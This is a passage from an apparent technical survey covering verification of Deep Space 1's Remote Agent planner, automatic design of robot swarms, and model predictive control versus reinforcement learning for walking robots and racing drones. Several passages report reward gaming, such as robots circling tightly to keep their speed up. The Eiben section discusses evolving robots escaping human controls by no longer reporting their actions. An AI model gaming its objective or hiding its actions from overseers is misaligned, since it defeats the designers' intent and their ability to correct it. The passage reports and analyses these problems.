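In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues at Ames applied the SPIN model checker to the core of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks. They then checked two requirements. The first, a safety property, was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second, a liveness property, was that whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it is eventually stopped. In temporal logic, the second is written □(broken → ◇informed), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The searches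 covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

SPIN exposed five errors. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its detailed account lists four, plus a minor inefficiency in which some code ran twice. One of the four violated the lock requirement and three violated the other requirement. The programmers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them.

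One error was in a background program, the daemon, which compared the table of locks with a database of the probe's actual state. It slept until one of them changed. A counter went up with every change, so that the daemon could notice any that happened while it was busy. The checker found this sequence:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the table with the database and finds no conflict | |
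| 2 | Reads the counter, sees no new change and decides to sleep | |
| 3 | | A locked condition fails, the counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | |
| 5 | Stays asleep | Tasks carry on relying on the failed condition |

The signal has no effect because it arrives after the daemon has checked the counter but before it has gone to sleep. The daemon would have detected a slightly earlier failure from the counter, and the signal from a slightly later one would have woken it. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the counter check and the start of sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

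### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the probe was healthy. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the test objectives met.

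By late afternoon they had found the cause, which was the same kind of gap as in the daemon. Two tasks in the executive took turns waking each other. One checked its counter, found nothing new and was about to wait when the other sent its signal. The first task missed the signal and went to sleep, and the second then waited for a reply that would never come. This had not happened in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed.

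The 1997 analysis did not catch this error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they had aimed to evaluate the technique and lacked the resources to check the whole executive. The model they checked was an informal simplification of part of the code, and they had not proved that it preserved every error. Every error they found in the model was also in the real program, but the program could have contained others that the model left out.

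After the failure, the same group tested whether their methods could have found the error. They received the code on Friday and gave themselves until Monday. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model of these. By Sunday morning, the checker had found the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for the tool because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. The checker added proof that the suspected deadlock could happen.

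Meanwhile, the Remote Agent team had written a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. A hand-written program may be easy to correct, but people still need time to trust the corrected version. In the months before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software because each would alter a system that had already passed its tests, and there was little time to repeat them.

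The team instead designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives and tested it overnight. They ran it on Friday 21 May with the error still in place, because the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time. Remote Agent met the remaining objectives, bringing the total to 100%. This showed that the system had the abilities the objectives were meant to demonstrate, such as planning on board and replanning after a failure, but two short runs give little evidence of how reliably it would do these things.

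### Correct reasoning, late answers and expert labour

In the four months before the flight, testers kept finding cases in which the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before finding a plan. The earlier tests had used turns of at most 20 minutes, but the probe's real turns could take over an hour. Shortening the test from six days to two had also removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to undo more of its choices.

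The team could not test all 172,800 seconds at which a two-day run might require a new plan, so they identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two more bugs, and further analysis showed that the planner would fail to produce a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times. This can happen even if every plan the planner does produce is valid, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

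Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports over two years, 233 of them about the planner. About 45% of the planner's reports concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer than 10% concerned the program that searched for plans. Writing the model took experts, and Bernard and colleagues admit that only one or two people on the team could write a mission's file of goals. The whole project cost $8 million, including an early prototype. In the 1997 analysis, building the model to be checked took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about a week.

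Other missions can use the search programs unchanged, and most of the models needed little revision as engineers learned more about the hardware. Menzies and Pecheur note that such models are often abstract enough for a model checker to use with only minor changes.

### Planners on spacecraft since then

Remote Agent's most successful early successor flew on the satellite Earth Observing One. Its planner chose new observations based on what other onboard programs, one of them trained, found in the satellite's images. The trial was meant to last six months, but the software ran the satellite from 2004 to 2017. Mars missions were slower to adopt the idea. According to JPL, engineers proposed the same planner for the Mars rovers in 2007 but did not get approval.

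A planner took over scheduling on the Perseverance rover in October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 it had run for more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities. It revises the rover's schedule about 16 times a day. The reasons include unexpected temperatures, the state of the battery, and activities that fail or finish early or late (Waldram, 2025, *Rollout of the Simple Planner*). Like Remote Agent, it adapts by repeatedly searching a model that people wrote.

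Learned systems have begun to do a different planning task, choosing a rover's route. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Perseverance drove a route that a vision-capable AI had created without human route planners.

Hand-written planners are now in routine use, but proofs about them remain rare. Before Perseverance's planner went into service, Chien wrote that it was verified through code reviews, extensive tests (including about a year of the rover's own operations data) and automatic tools that scan code for common mistakes. He was optimistic about formal methods but described several obstacles. Engineers struggle to write exact specifications, to represent time, geometry and resources together, and to search such large spaces, and few people have the necessary expertise. Even the space shuttle's highly verified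 software had about one remaining defect per 10,000 lines. At that rate, the planner's roughly 56,000 lines would contain five or six defects.

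## Robot swarms designed by evolution, by assembling modules and by people

A robot swarm is a group of robots with no leader, in which each robot acts on what it can sense nearby. People define a task for the whole group, such as gathering in a shelter, but have to program the individual robots, and there is no general method for working out what each one should do. Designers usually write a program, test it on a simulated swarm, revise it and test it again. Swarms are therefore a good test of the prediction by Harvey and colleagues that hand design would fail once too many parts interact. The parts of a swarm are whole robots, and nobody knows in advance which ones will meet or when.

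Researchers at IRIDIA, a laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, compared three ways of designing controllers for robot swarms. They gave the same tasks to an evolutionary method, a program that assembles hand-written modules, and human designers, then ran the resulting controllers on real robots.

The robots were 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled machines seven centimetres across with a top speed of 16 centimetres per second. Each has eight sensors that detect obstacles within three centimetres and also measure light. Three more sensors distinguish black, grey and white floor, and a separate board gives the distance and direction of other e-pucks within 70 centimetres. Each run lasted two minutes, in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres.

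### One generation of evolution

The evolutionary method, EvoStick, produces a neural network with 24 inputs for the sensor readings and two outputs, one for each wheel. The network has no hidden layer, and 50 numbers between −5 and 5 determine its behavior. All 20 robots run copies of it.

EvoStick starts with 100 random networks. In each generation it runs every network ten times in a simulator and averages the scores. The best 20 go into the next generation unchanged, and mutated copies of them fill the other 80 places. EvoStick mutates a network by adding to each of its 50 parameters a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

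A toy version shows the arithmetic. It has five networks with two parameters each, tests each network twice and keeps only the best one:

| Network | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, −0.5 | 8 | 12 | 10 | Dropped |
| B | 3.0, 0.4 | 15 | 17 | 16 | Kept |
| C | −2.1, 1.9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Dropped |
| D | 0.3, 2.2 | 19 | 5 | 12 | Dropped |
| E | −4.0, −1.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Dropped |

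B survives, although D had the best single run. Four mutated copies of B take the empty places. Adding −0.3 and 0.5 to B's parameters, for example, gives a network with parameters 2.7 and 0.9. If this copy scores higher than B and the other copies in the next round, it becomes the new parent. Scores can improve for many generations without anyone working out why one set of parameters scores higher than another.

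The full version used 1,000 simulated runs per generation. It was allowed 200,000 runs for each task, enough for nearly 200 generations and equal to about nine months of simulated swarm time. A cluster with 400 processor cores completed these runs in two hours and twenty minutes.

### Searching over hand-written behaviours

The rival method, Vanilla, also searches automatically, but it combines twelve modules written by people. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, move towards or away from light, and move towards or away from neighbours. All except "stop" include obstacle avoidance. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor, a crowd of neighbours or a fixed probability. Vanilla joins up to four behaviours into a state machine, with up to four switches leading out of each, and tunes settings such as the probabilities.

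People can read a controller assembled from modules. In one example from *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), the robot moves towards its neighbours until it is on black floor, where it stops. While stopped, it has a one-in-four chance of setting off again every tenth of a second, and it always sets off if the floor is grey.

Vanilla finds a good machine by generating random ones and racing them. Each round adds another simulated starting situation, and a statistical test removes any machine that does significantly worse than another. Its successor, Chocolate, uses the same modules but repeats the race, generating most new candidates by slightly varying the survivors of the last one. This is also a form of variation and selection, so Chocolate differs from EvoStick mainly in what it searches. EvoStick can set 50 numbers freely, while Chocolate can only combine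 and tune twelve modules that experts wrote.

### The contest with human designers

The human designers in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) were five doctoral researchers with about two years' experience in swarm robotics. Each first invented a task without knowing which modules Vanilla had, so they could not tailor the tasks to it. Each then spent four hours writing a controller for a colleague's task in any way they liked, and four hours writing one for another colleague's task using only Vanilla's modules. Like the automatic methods, they could test their work only in simulation.

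Each approach produced one controller per task, and each controller ran ten times on the real swarm, which made 200 runs in all.

| Task | Result on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a white shelter with walls on three sides | Vanilla and the designers using modules did best |
| Form a connected network covering the largest possible area | EvoStick and the designers using modules did best |
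| Spread over the arena but stay off three black areas | All four within a few centimetres of one another |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick clearly worst, with four complete failures in ten runs |
| Gather on a black circle | Vanilla slightly ahead of both groups of designers, EvoStick last |

Across the five tasks, the designers who used Vanilla's modules ranked first and Vanilla second, with EvoStick and the designers who could write whatever they wanted significantly behind. Because the designers who used the modules chose from the same set of state machines as Vanilla, Francesca and colleagues attributed Vanilla's loss to its weak search algorithm.

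The researchers had expected the unrestricted designers to do best. Those designers' controllers scored well in simulation but much worse on real robots, so hand-written code has a reality gap too. The rules of the contest made this more likely, since an engineer who could try the code on a few e-pucks would probably notice such problems and fix them.

In 2015 the group compared Chocolate with Vanilla and with the module-based controllers that human designers had written for the first study. They reran all three because the robots, batteries and lamps had aged. Across 150 runs, Chocolate did significantly better than both. It clearly beat the human designers' controllers in the two gathering tasks, but had little or no lead over them in the other three.

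Francesca and colleagues describe Chocolate as the first automatic design method for swarms to outperform human designers in a controlled experiment. They did not test it against the unrestricted designers but infer that it would beat them too, because those designers had lost to the ones using modules. The evidence on human performance is also limited, because all five designers came from the same laboratory and are among the paper's authors, and each worked alone for a few hours. Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that these designers do not represent swarm engineers in general.

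A later experiment gives a clearer example of automatic search finding a useful behaviour that human designers mostly missed. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, simulated five shepherd robots that had to group, scatter or herd ten "sheep" robots. The sheep reacted to coloured lights on the shepherds, but neither the three human designers nor the automatic methods were given information about how. The designers had modules for colour signals but seldom used them, and mostly made the shepherds drive up close to the sheep. Both automatic methods produced shepherds that used the colours, and these did significantly better. One method evolved neural networks and the other assembled modules, and their scores were about equal. However, the experiment used no real robots, and earlier work at the same laboratory had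 shown that equal scores in simulation can be misleading about performance on real robots.

### Good in simulation, poor on the floor

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks on five tasks, including foraging and driving through a gate in the right direction. The nine included EvoStick and much more advanced algorithms, some of which also evolve the network's wiring. Each method produced ten controllers per task, so that one lucky or unlucky design could not decide the result. For comparison, Hasselmann and colleagues added Chocolate and a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn for a random time.

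In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and significantly better than the random walk. On 20 real e-pucks, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and at most marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's performance also dropped on the real robots, but much less. The advanced algorithms had no useful advantage over EvoStick, even in simulation.

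Some of the causes were visible in the robots' movements. Simulated robots slipped along the walls and past each other, but real ones got stuck, and the evolved swarms formed clumps, mostly against the walls. The simulated robots also circled in good order because they were identical. Real e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so many of their circles were squashed and irregular.

The random walk, the most informative control, performed almost the same in simulation and reality. This suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the problem arose when a search optimised controllers inside it. All the methods already included the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting positions.

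### Why a freer search can do worse

Hasselmann and colleagues explain the result by analogy with overfitting. A straight line fitted to ten noisy measurements will miss most of them by a little. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten, but it often predicts an eleventh badly because it fits the noise as well as the trend. Similarly, a search that can set every weight in a network may find behaviour that works only because simulated robots slide along walls. Chocolate cannot express most of that behaviour, so it is less likely to produce controllers that work only in simulation, but it also excludes some good controllers.

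This account also fits the 2014 result, in which controllers designed by people without restrictions lost more performance on the real robots than those designed by people restricted to modules. However, none of these experiments varied freedom alone. Chocolate's modules contain obstacle avoidance written by experts, and its state machine keeps track of which behaviour is active, whereas EvoStick's network responds only to the current readings. These differences may explain some of Chocolate's advantage. If freedom alone explained the results, larger networks should also have done worse than small ones. Two of the nine evolutionary methods used networks with about 350 weights instead of 50, and on the real robots they did about as well as the others. This is only weak evidence against the account, because all the evolved networks already performed close to the random walk and could not have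 done much worse.

The findings also come mainly from one laboratory, which invented Chocolate, and from simple tasks on small robots with noisy sensors. Other groups have had mixed results when comparing evolution with hand design. In *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2023), evolved controllers had a higher average score than a hand-designed one in three of five comparisons and a lower average score in the other two.

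The Brussels contests also cover only offline design, in which the whole search takes place in simulation and the controller is then loaded onto the robots unchanged. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes using real robots earlier, in a cycle of measuring the robots (about $80 each), building the measurements into the simulator, and revising both when they disagree. Hasselmann and colleagues doubt that such corrections carry over to new robots and tasks. They prefer to limit the search, for instance by stopping evolution before it adapts too closely to the simulator.

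### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Even with a perfect simulator, a search can raise its score in a way nobody wanted. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026), one task rewarded three simulated robots for their average speed. Human operators demonstrated it by sending the robots straight across the arena, which lowered their average speed whenever a robot stopped at a wall to turn. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning drove the robots in circles so tight that they were almost turning on the spot. This kept their speed up and avoided the walls, and nothing in the reward required the robots to get anywhere.

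Evolution also selects for what the score measures, even when that differs from what the designer intended. Harvey and colleagues, for example, scored networks by their average performance across runs and got unreliable networks.

Careful designers try to close such loopholes in advance. In the gate task of Hasselmann and colleagues, the score is the number of crossings in the right direction minus the number in the wrong one. Without the subtraction, a robot could earn points indefinitely by shuttling back and forth. Kraus and Kuckling point out that a score based only on the final outcome may give the search too little guidance at the start, when every candidate fails, but that also rewarding a particular way of reaching the outcome makes the score easier to exploit.

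As an alternative, they trained networks to imitate human demonstrations. This worked reasonably well for simple tasks such as standing still or gathering, but failed at foraging. Human demonstrations of foraging usually scored above 150, while the robots imitating them moved quickly and at random and found the right places by accident.

### Evolution and human control

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) raises a broader objection, mainly to robots that evolve in the physical world. In such a system, software mutates or combines the digital plans of successful robots, and 3D printers and assembly arms build the offspring. People have less influence over the result because they design the process rather than the robots themselves. Selection favours whatever performs the task best and ignores side effects. Robots might, for example, take houses apart for the stones or cut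 up car tyres for the rubber. The paper also warns that robots could multiply until they exhaust local resources, or come to dominate human decisions, perhaps benevolently.

Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in central facilities, where people could limit their numbers, test each new robot and shut the process down. Staff could also inspect a robot's digital plan and destroy it before anyone builds the machine. This resembles the way Diana Spears re-checked robot plans after every change, although a safety test is weaker than a proof. Eiben and colleagues add that evolving robots could adapt to escape these controls, for example by no longer reporting what they do, so people would have to keep revising the controls.

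These harms are hypothetical. In 2021 the authors expected the first robots that reproduce at least semi-autonomously to appear within a decade. Much of the argument does not apply to EvoStick, because its evolution ends before the robots start work, the network stays fixed afterwards, and no robot builds another. The point about side effects does apply, because EvoStick selects for the score alone and produces 50 numbers from which a reader can predict little of what the swarm will do.

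Using modules partly addresses both objections. Every behaviour that lets a Chocolate robot move also makes it avoid obstacles, so the search cannot discard obstacle avoidance even if ramming other robots would raise the score. People can also read the finished state machine before they load it. But Chocolate maximises whatever score it is given, and a flawed score can still produce an unwanted combination of acceptable behaviours. Reading one robot's rules also does not reveal what 20 robots will do together, which was the original difficulty of designing swarms.

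A safeguard can also be separate from the controller. On Kraus and Kuckling's real robots, a protective layer overrode the trained network when a collision threatened and turned the robot until its path was clear. The simulator had allowed collisions and did not include this layer, so the layer changed how the swarm performed. Compared with simulation, the real robots gathered less closely and drove more slowly when the task was to go fast, but they did better when the task called for a steady low speed.

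### The price of modules, and work since 2024

Using modules prevents some mistakes in the search, but it leaves more of the work to people. Hasselmann notes in a doctoral thesis that writing modules takes expertise in swarm robotics, while evolving a network requires much less of it. According to *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, people must choose the robot, the modules, how the modules fit together, the simulator and the search algorithm before automatic design can begin. That project needed modules for robots that leave artificial scent trails by shining ultraviolet light on a coated floor.

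A set of modules also limits what the swarm can do. *AutoMoDe-Mate* reports that existing modules were inadequate for tasks in which robots must arrange themselves in space. A method with a new module for such tasks did significantly better than both Chocolate and an evolutionary method, in experiments that included 20 real e-pucks. How well the modular approach adapts therefore depends partly on whether the modules' designers foresaw the kind of task, much as Remote Agent could repair only what its models could express.

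In *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), Kegeleirs and Birattari, both of IRIDIA, wrote that the reality gap remained a central concern, especially for evolution, and that reinforcement learning for swarms seemed to suffer from it too. They also described a "deployment gap", in which a controller that works on one type of robot may fail on another. Methods that resist the reality gap only partly resist the deployment gap. However, *Mercator*, which presents a newer robot for swarm research, reports that controllers assembled from modules for the e-puck needed only minimal adjustment to run on the new robot.

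Researchers still use evolution. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) uses two evolutionary algorithms alongside reinforcement learning, chosen partly because they are simple to implement and need little tuning. Language models can also write a swarm's control code. *Auto-HSI* (2026) uses them to generate code on demand, so that a person can direct the swarm while it operates.

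Proofs about swarms are still rare. A swarm of 20 robots with four behaviours each has about a trillion joint states (4²⁰), not counting the robots' positions. Kegeleirs and Birattari name this kind of state explosion as a main obstacle to formal verification. One earlier design method used model checking, and its developers tried it on swarms of up to 20 e-pucks, but Francesca and colleagues note that it requires extensive knowledge of the task. More often, researchers assume that a swarm will tolerate the loss of a few robots, or demonstrate this with a handful of examples.

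As of June 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no commercial or industrial use of a robot swarm. They attribute much of this to the robots' sensors and motors, which are so limited that in most foraging experiments the robots do not pick anything up.

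## Walking and racing robots: model predictive control against reinforcement learning

The neural networks that researchers in Brussels evolved in simulation did little better than a random walk when run on real robots. Engineers also use simulation to train networks for walking robots, and many of those networks work on the real machine without further training. The main alternative is model predictive control, which replans many times a second from a hand-written model. With either method, a legged robot moves its body by pushing on the ground. Its feet cannot pull on the ground, and they slip when the sideways force exceeds what friction can hold.

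### Planning a quarter of a second ahead

Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, describe a typical version of model predictive control, which they used on HECTOR, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The model treats the robot as one rigid block on massless legs. The state x contains the block's position, orientation and velocities, and the input u contains the forces and turning moments at the feet. A hundred times a second, the controller searches for the inputs that minimise

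Σₖ [(xₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₁)ᵀ Q (xₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₁) + uₖᵀ R uₖ]

over the next ten steps of 0.025 seconds each, where r is the desired state. This quarter of a second is called the horizon. Each part of the problem has a physical meaning:

| Part of the problem | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cost weighted by Q | Penalises departures from the desired height, orientation and speed |
| Cost weighted by R | Penalises large forces |
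| xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ | Makes the plan obey the laws of motion, simplified to linear equations around the present state |
| u = 0 for a foot in the air | Lets only a foot on the ground push |
| −μF_z ≤ F_x, F_y ≤ μF_z | Keeps the sideways forces F_x and F_y within what friction can hold, given the downward load F_z and the friction coefficient μ |
| 0 ≤ F_z ≤ 500 newtons | Stops the foot from pulling on the ground or pressing too hard |
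| Limits on the moment at the foot | Stop the foot from tipping over its heel or toe |

If a foot presses down with 100 newtons and the engineers have set the friction coefficient μ to 0.5, the plan can use up to 50 newtons of sideways force in each direction. On a wet floor where the true coefficient is 0.1, the foot starts to slide at about 10 newtons.

The problem contains no limit on motor torque. The controller converts the planned forces into joint torques afterwards, so the cap on F_z limits the torques only indirectly. Engineers can add a condition such as −τ_max ≤ τ ≤ τ_max if the model includes the joints, but a larger model takes longer to solve. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) leaves individual joint torques out of its controller for the 25-kilogram MIT Humanoid to keep the computation manageable.

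People also design the parts that the optimisation does not cover, including a timetable for when each foot is on the ground, a curve for the swinging foot to follow and a rule for where it lands. HECTOR's rule places the foot ahead of the hip by half the distance the body will travel in the rest of the step, plus a correction for unwanted speed. If the robot is moving at the intended 0.5 metres per second with 0.2 seconds left in the step, the foot lands five centimetres ahead.

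Some recent controllers need fewer simplifications. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm could plan with the general-purpose physics simulator MuJoCo fast enough to make a real quadruped walk on two legs and to control a full-sized humanoid.

### Training thousands of simulated robots

Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation to before the robot starts work. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a network for the Unitree B1, a large quadruped. The network receives sensor readings, its own previous output and the speed the user wants, and it outputs a torque for each of the 12 joints. The reward has 16 terms, including these:

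| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 7 × exp(−error/0.25) |
| Moving the legs in a regular gait | Weight 10 |
| Keeping each foot in the air for more than 0.3 seconds | Weight 5 |
| Tilting the body | Weight −3 |
| Letting a foot slide on the ground | Weight −0.5 |
| Using torque | −0.0005 per newton-metre |

A robot that matches the commanded speed exactly earns 7 points from the first term, and one that is off by 0.25 metres per second earns about 2.6. The torque term subtracts only half a point for a thousand newton-metres, so it discourages waste but does not limit torque.

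Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and varied their physical parameters at random, a technique called domain randomisation. The friction coefficient ranged from 0.4 to 1.1, and the masses of the body parts from 0.8 to 1.3 times their nominal values. Every 10 to 15 seconds, a simulated push gave the robot a random velocity of up to half a metre per second. The terrain became harder as training went on. A gait that works at only one level of friction scores badly across these robots, so training favours gaits that tolerate the whole range.

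Training took about 16 hours, after which the network no longer changed. In use, it computes torques directly from the sensor readings, without solving an optimisation problem. The simulated B1 reached 3.5 metres per second and climbed stairs without a camera, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had not yet tested the network on the physical robot. They also noticed that the simulated robot swung its legs for too long at low speeds, probably because training rewarded time in the air.

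Roboticists had shown in 2020 that this kind of training could transfer to difficult real ground. The quadruped ANYmal walked through mud, snow and rubble using a network trained only on simulated rigid terrain. However, *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that domain randomisation trades some performance for robustness and leads to cautious controllers. The paper instead proposes a form of model predictive control that estimates disturbances while the robot walks.

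### The two methods side by side

Direct comparisons under equal conditions are scarce. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) tested both methods on a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, walking straight at a constant speed in the MuJoCo simulator. The learned controller handled pushes better and used energy more efficiently. Model predictive control spread the effort more evenly across the joints and recovered better from larger disturbances. Akki's thesis on the same comparison, *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robot Locomotion*, adds that the learned controller relied heavily on the torque of a single joint and that model predictive control recovered faster from stumbles.

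The learned controller did worse on slippery and uneven ground than on the flat surface where it had trained, which shows a drawback of narrow training. Akki and Chen did not run model predictive control on the slippery and uneven ground, so their results don't show which method handles it better.

Kamohara and colleagues tested both model predictive control and reinforcement learning on rough ground. On simulated stairs with ten-centimetre steps, model predictive control completed 1% of 100 runs and a network trained with standard rewards completed 15%. Model predictive control failed partly because it lifted the robot's feet only ten centimetres by default, the same height as the steps.

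The two methods can be very close in precision. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) compared a learned controller with the model-based one that Unitree builds into its quadruped. Both followed changing speed commands with a similar small delay. When the commands changed quickly and by large amounts, the robot's feet slipped under the model-based controller, so the test continued with gentler commands. The learned controller kept the robot upright through three kicks.

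A robot's behaviour is usually easier to change under model predictive control than under reinforcement learning. Engineers can adjust the controller's weights, speed or step height while the robot runs, whereas teaching a network a new behaviour normally requires a new reward and more training. The advantage shrinks when the controller's model is poor, because engineers then have to retune the controller on the real machine.

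### Why learning won the drone race

The most thorough comparison of the two methods comes from racing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, flew a small four-rotor drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. They compared three controllers:

- Trajectory tracking first spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at each moment. Model predictive control then minimises the squared deviation from this timetable.
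- Contouring control starts from a path without fixed times. Model predictive control maximises progress along the path while penalising distance from it.
- The learned controller has neither a path nor a timetable. At each step it earns the reduction in its distance to the next gate, minus 0.01 times its rate of rotation. Finishing earns 10 points and a collision costs 10.

The learned controller's reward at step k is ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖, where g is the centre of the next gate, pₖ is the drone's position at step k and ωₖ is its rotation rate. A drone that moves from 5 metres to 4.8 metres from the gate's centre earns 0.2 points before the rotation penalty.

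Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with a simple model of the drone. They then tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives the success rate and the average lap time:

| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
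| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The hand-designed controllers flew the fastest laps when the model was nearly right, but failed when it was wrong. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. Once the drone falls behind schedule, the controller steers towards positions it can no longer reach in time, and the drone may cut a corner and hit a gate.

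Earlier teams had made both model-based methods work on real drones by slowing them down. With a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every lap, at 6.12 seconds each. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The learned controller was much faster than either, but its 85% success rate was below the tracker's. For a robot that must not crash, the slowed-down tracker might be the better choice.

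Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning had won because it optimised better or because it had a better objective. To test the first explanation, they trained a network to minimise the same tracking cost as model predictive control. The network followed the trajectory less accurately than model predictive control, and both controllers failed in the realistic simulation, so learning was no better at optimising the same objective.

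To test the second, they trained two networks with the same learning algorithm, one to follow the timetable and the other to make progress towards the gates. They left out domain randomisation, so it could not explain any difference. Both networks flew well on the simple model. In the realistic simulation, the network trained to follow the timetable failed, while the one trained on gate progress passed every gate. It had learned to fly closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

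These results support the conclusion that reinforcement learning performed better because it optimised a better objective. Contouring control, which drops the timetable but keeps the path, also supports this, as its success rates fell between those of the other two methods. However, nobody ran model predictive control on the gate-progress objective, because classical methods cannot optimise it. The effect of the objective is therefore hard to separate completely from that of the optimiser, and being able to use such an objective is itself an advantage of reinforcement learning.

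In June 2022, the learned controller also raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week, and set the best lap times. Its training had taken ten minutes on a single workstation. On another track, with a more powerful drone, it completed all 15 laps and reached 108 kilometres per hour. The controller had considerable advantages over the pilots, because it received nearly perfect measurements of the drone's position from an external motion-capture system and reacted with less delay.

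A learned controller can also win without motion capture. Swift, a learned system described in *Race to Recovery* (October 2026), beat champion drone pilots using only its onboard sensors. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is the strongest demonstrated approach to driving and flying at the limit of control. It also describes a network that achieved superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. The network's reward combined progress along the centre line with a penalty for hitting walls. *Race to Recovery* equates this reward with the objective of contouring control, optimised directly instead of through a planner. In that case, the advantage of learning may have come more from removing the planner than from changing the objective.

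### Using a model to guide training

A simple reward can also produce useless behaviour, as it did with the swarm robots that drove in tight circles to keep their speed up. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped in simulation with a two-term reward for following a commanded speed and moving forward. The quadruped learned to vibrate its legs, and a simulated two-legged walker learned to drag its torso along the ground. The usual remedy is to add terms to the reward until the gait looks right. Xing and colleagues used a reward of this kind, with 21 terms, for comparison.

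Their alternative takes the desired gait from model predictive control:

1. A model-based controller walks the same simulated robot, and the computer records what happens.
2. The network trains by trial and error, storing its experience in a memory from which the learning algorithm draws examples.
3. The researchers add recordings from the model-based controller until they make up a quarter of this memory.
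4. The algorithm scores the recordings with the ordinary reward. It does not train the network to copy the recorded actions, but the recordings change which situations it learns from.

In all five training runs, the simulated Go2 learned a regular trot. It followed a command of 0.5 metres per second with a typical error of 0.067 metres per second, compared with 0.091 for the network trained with 21 terms. When the researchers replaced the trotting recordings with bounding ones, the robot learned to bound. Setting up the model-based controller took less than half a day per experiment.

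The method failed to produce regular gaits from larger shares of recordings on the walker. In simulated push tests, the Go2 never recovered from sideways pushes of 1.5 metres per second. The physical robot trotted stably, but its tests produced no comparable measurements.

Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023) used a more direct form of imitation in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, rewarding a network for reproducing the movements and torques of a model-based controller. They ran the network on the Mini-Cheetah quadruped over varied outdoor terrain and found cases where it outperformed model-based controllers. The controller's movements were already consistent with the robot's physics, so the researchers did not have to adapt movements from an animal or a person.

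### Adding learned corrections to a model-based controller

Other hybrids keep the model-based controller running on the robot. Jeon and colleagues compute the torque at each joint as τ = τ_MPC + 0.1 × τ_learned, where τ_learned comes from a neural network. During training, the model-based controller ran alongside the network in more than a thousand simulations at once. The network's reward accounted for things the model left out, for example by penalizing collisions between the robot's legs.

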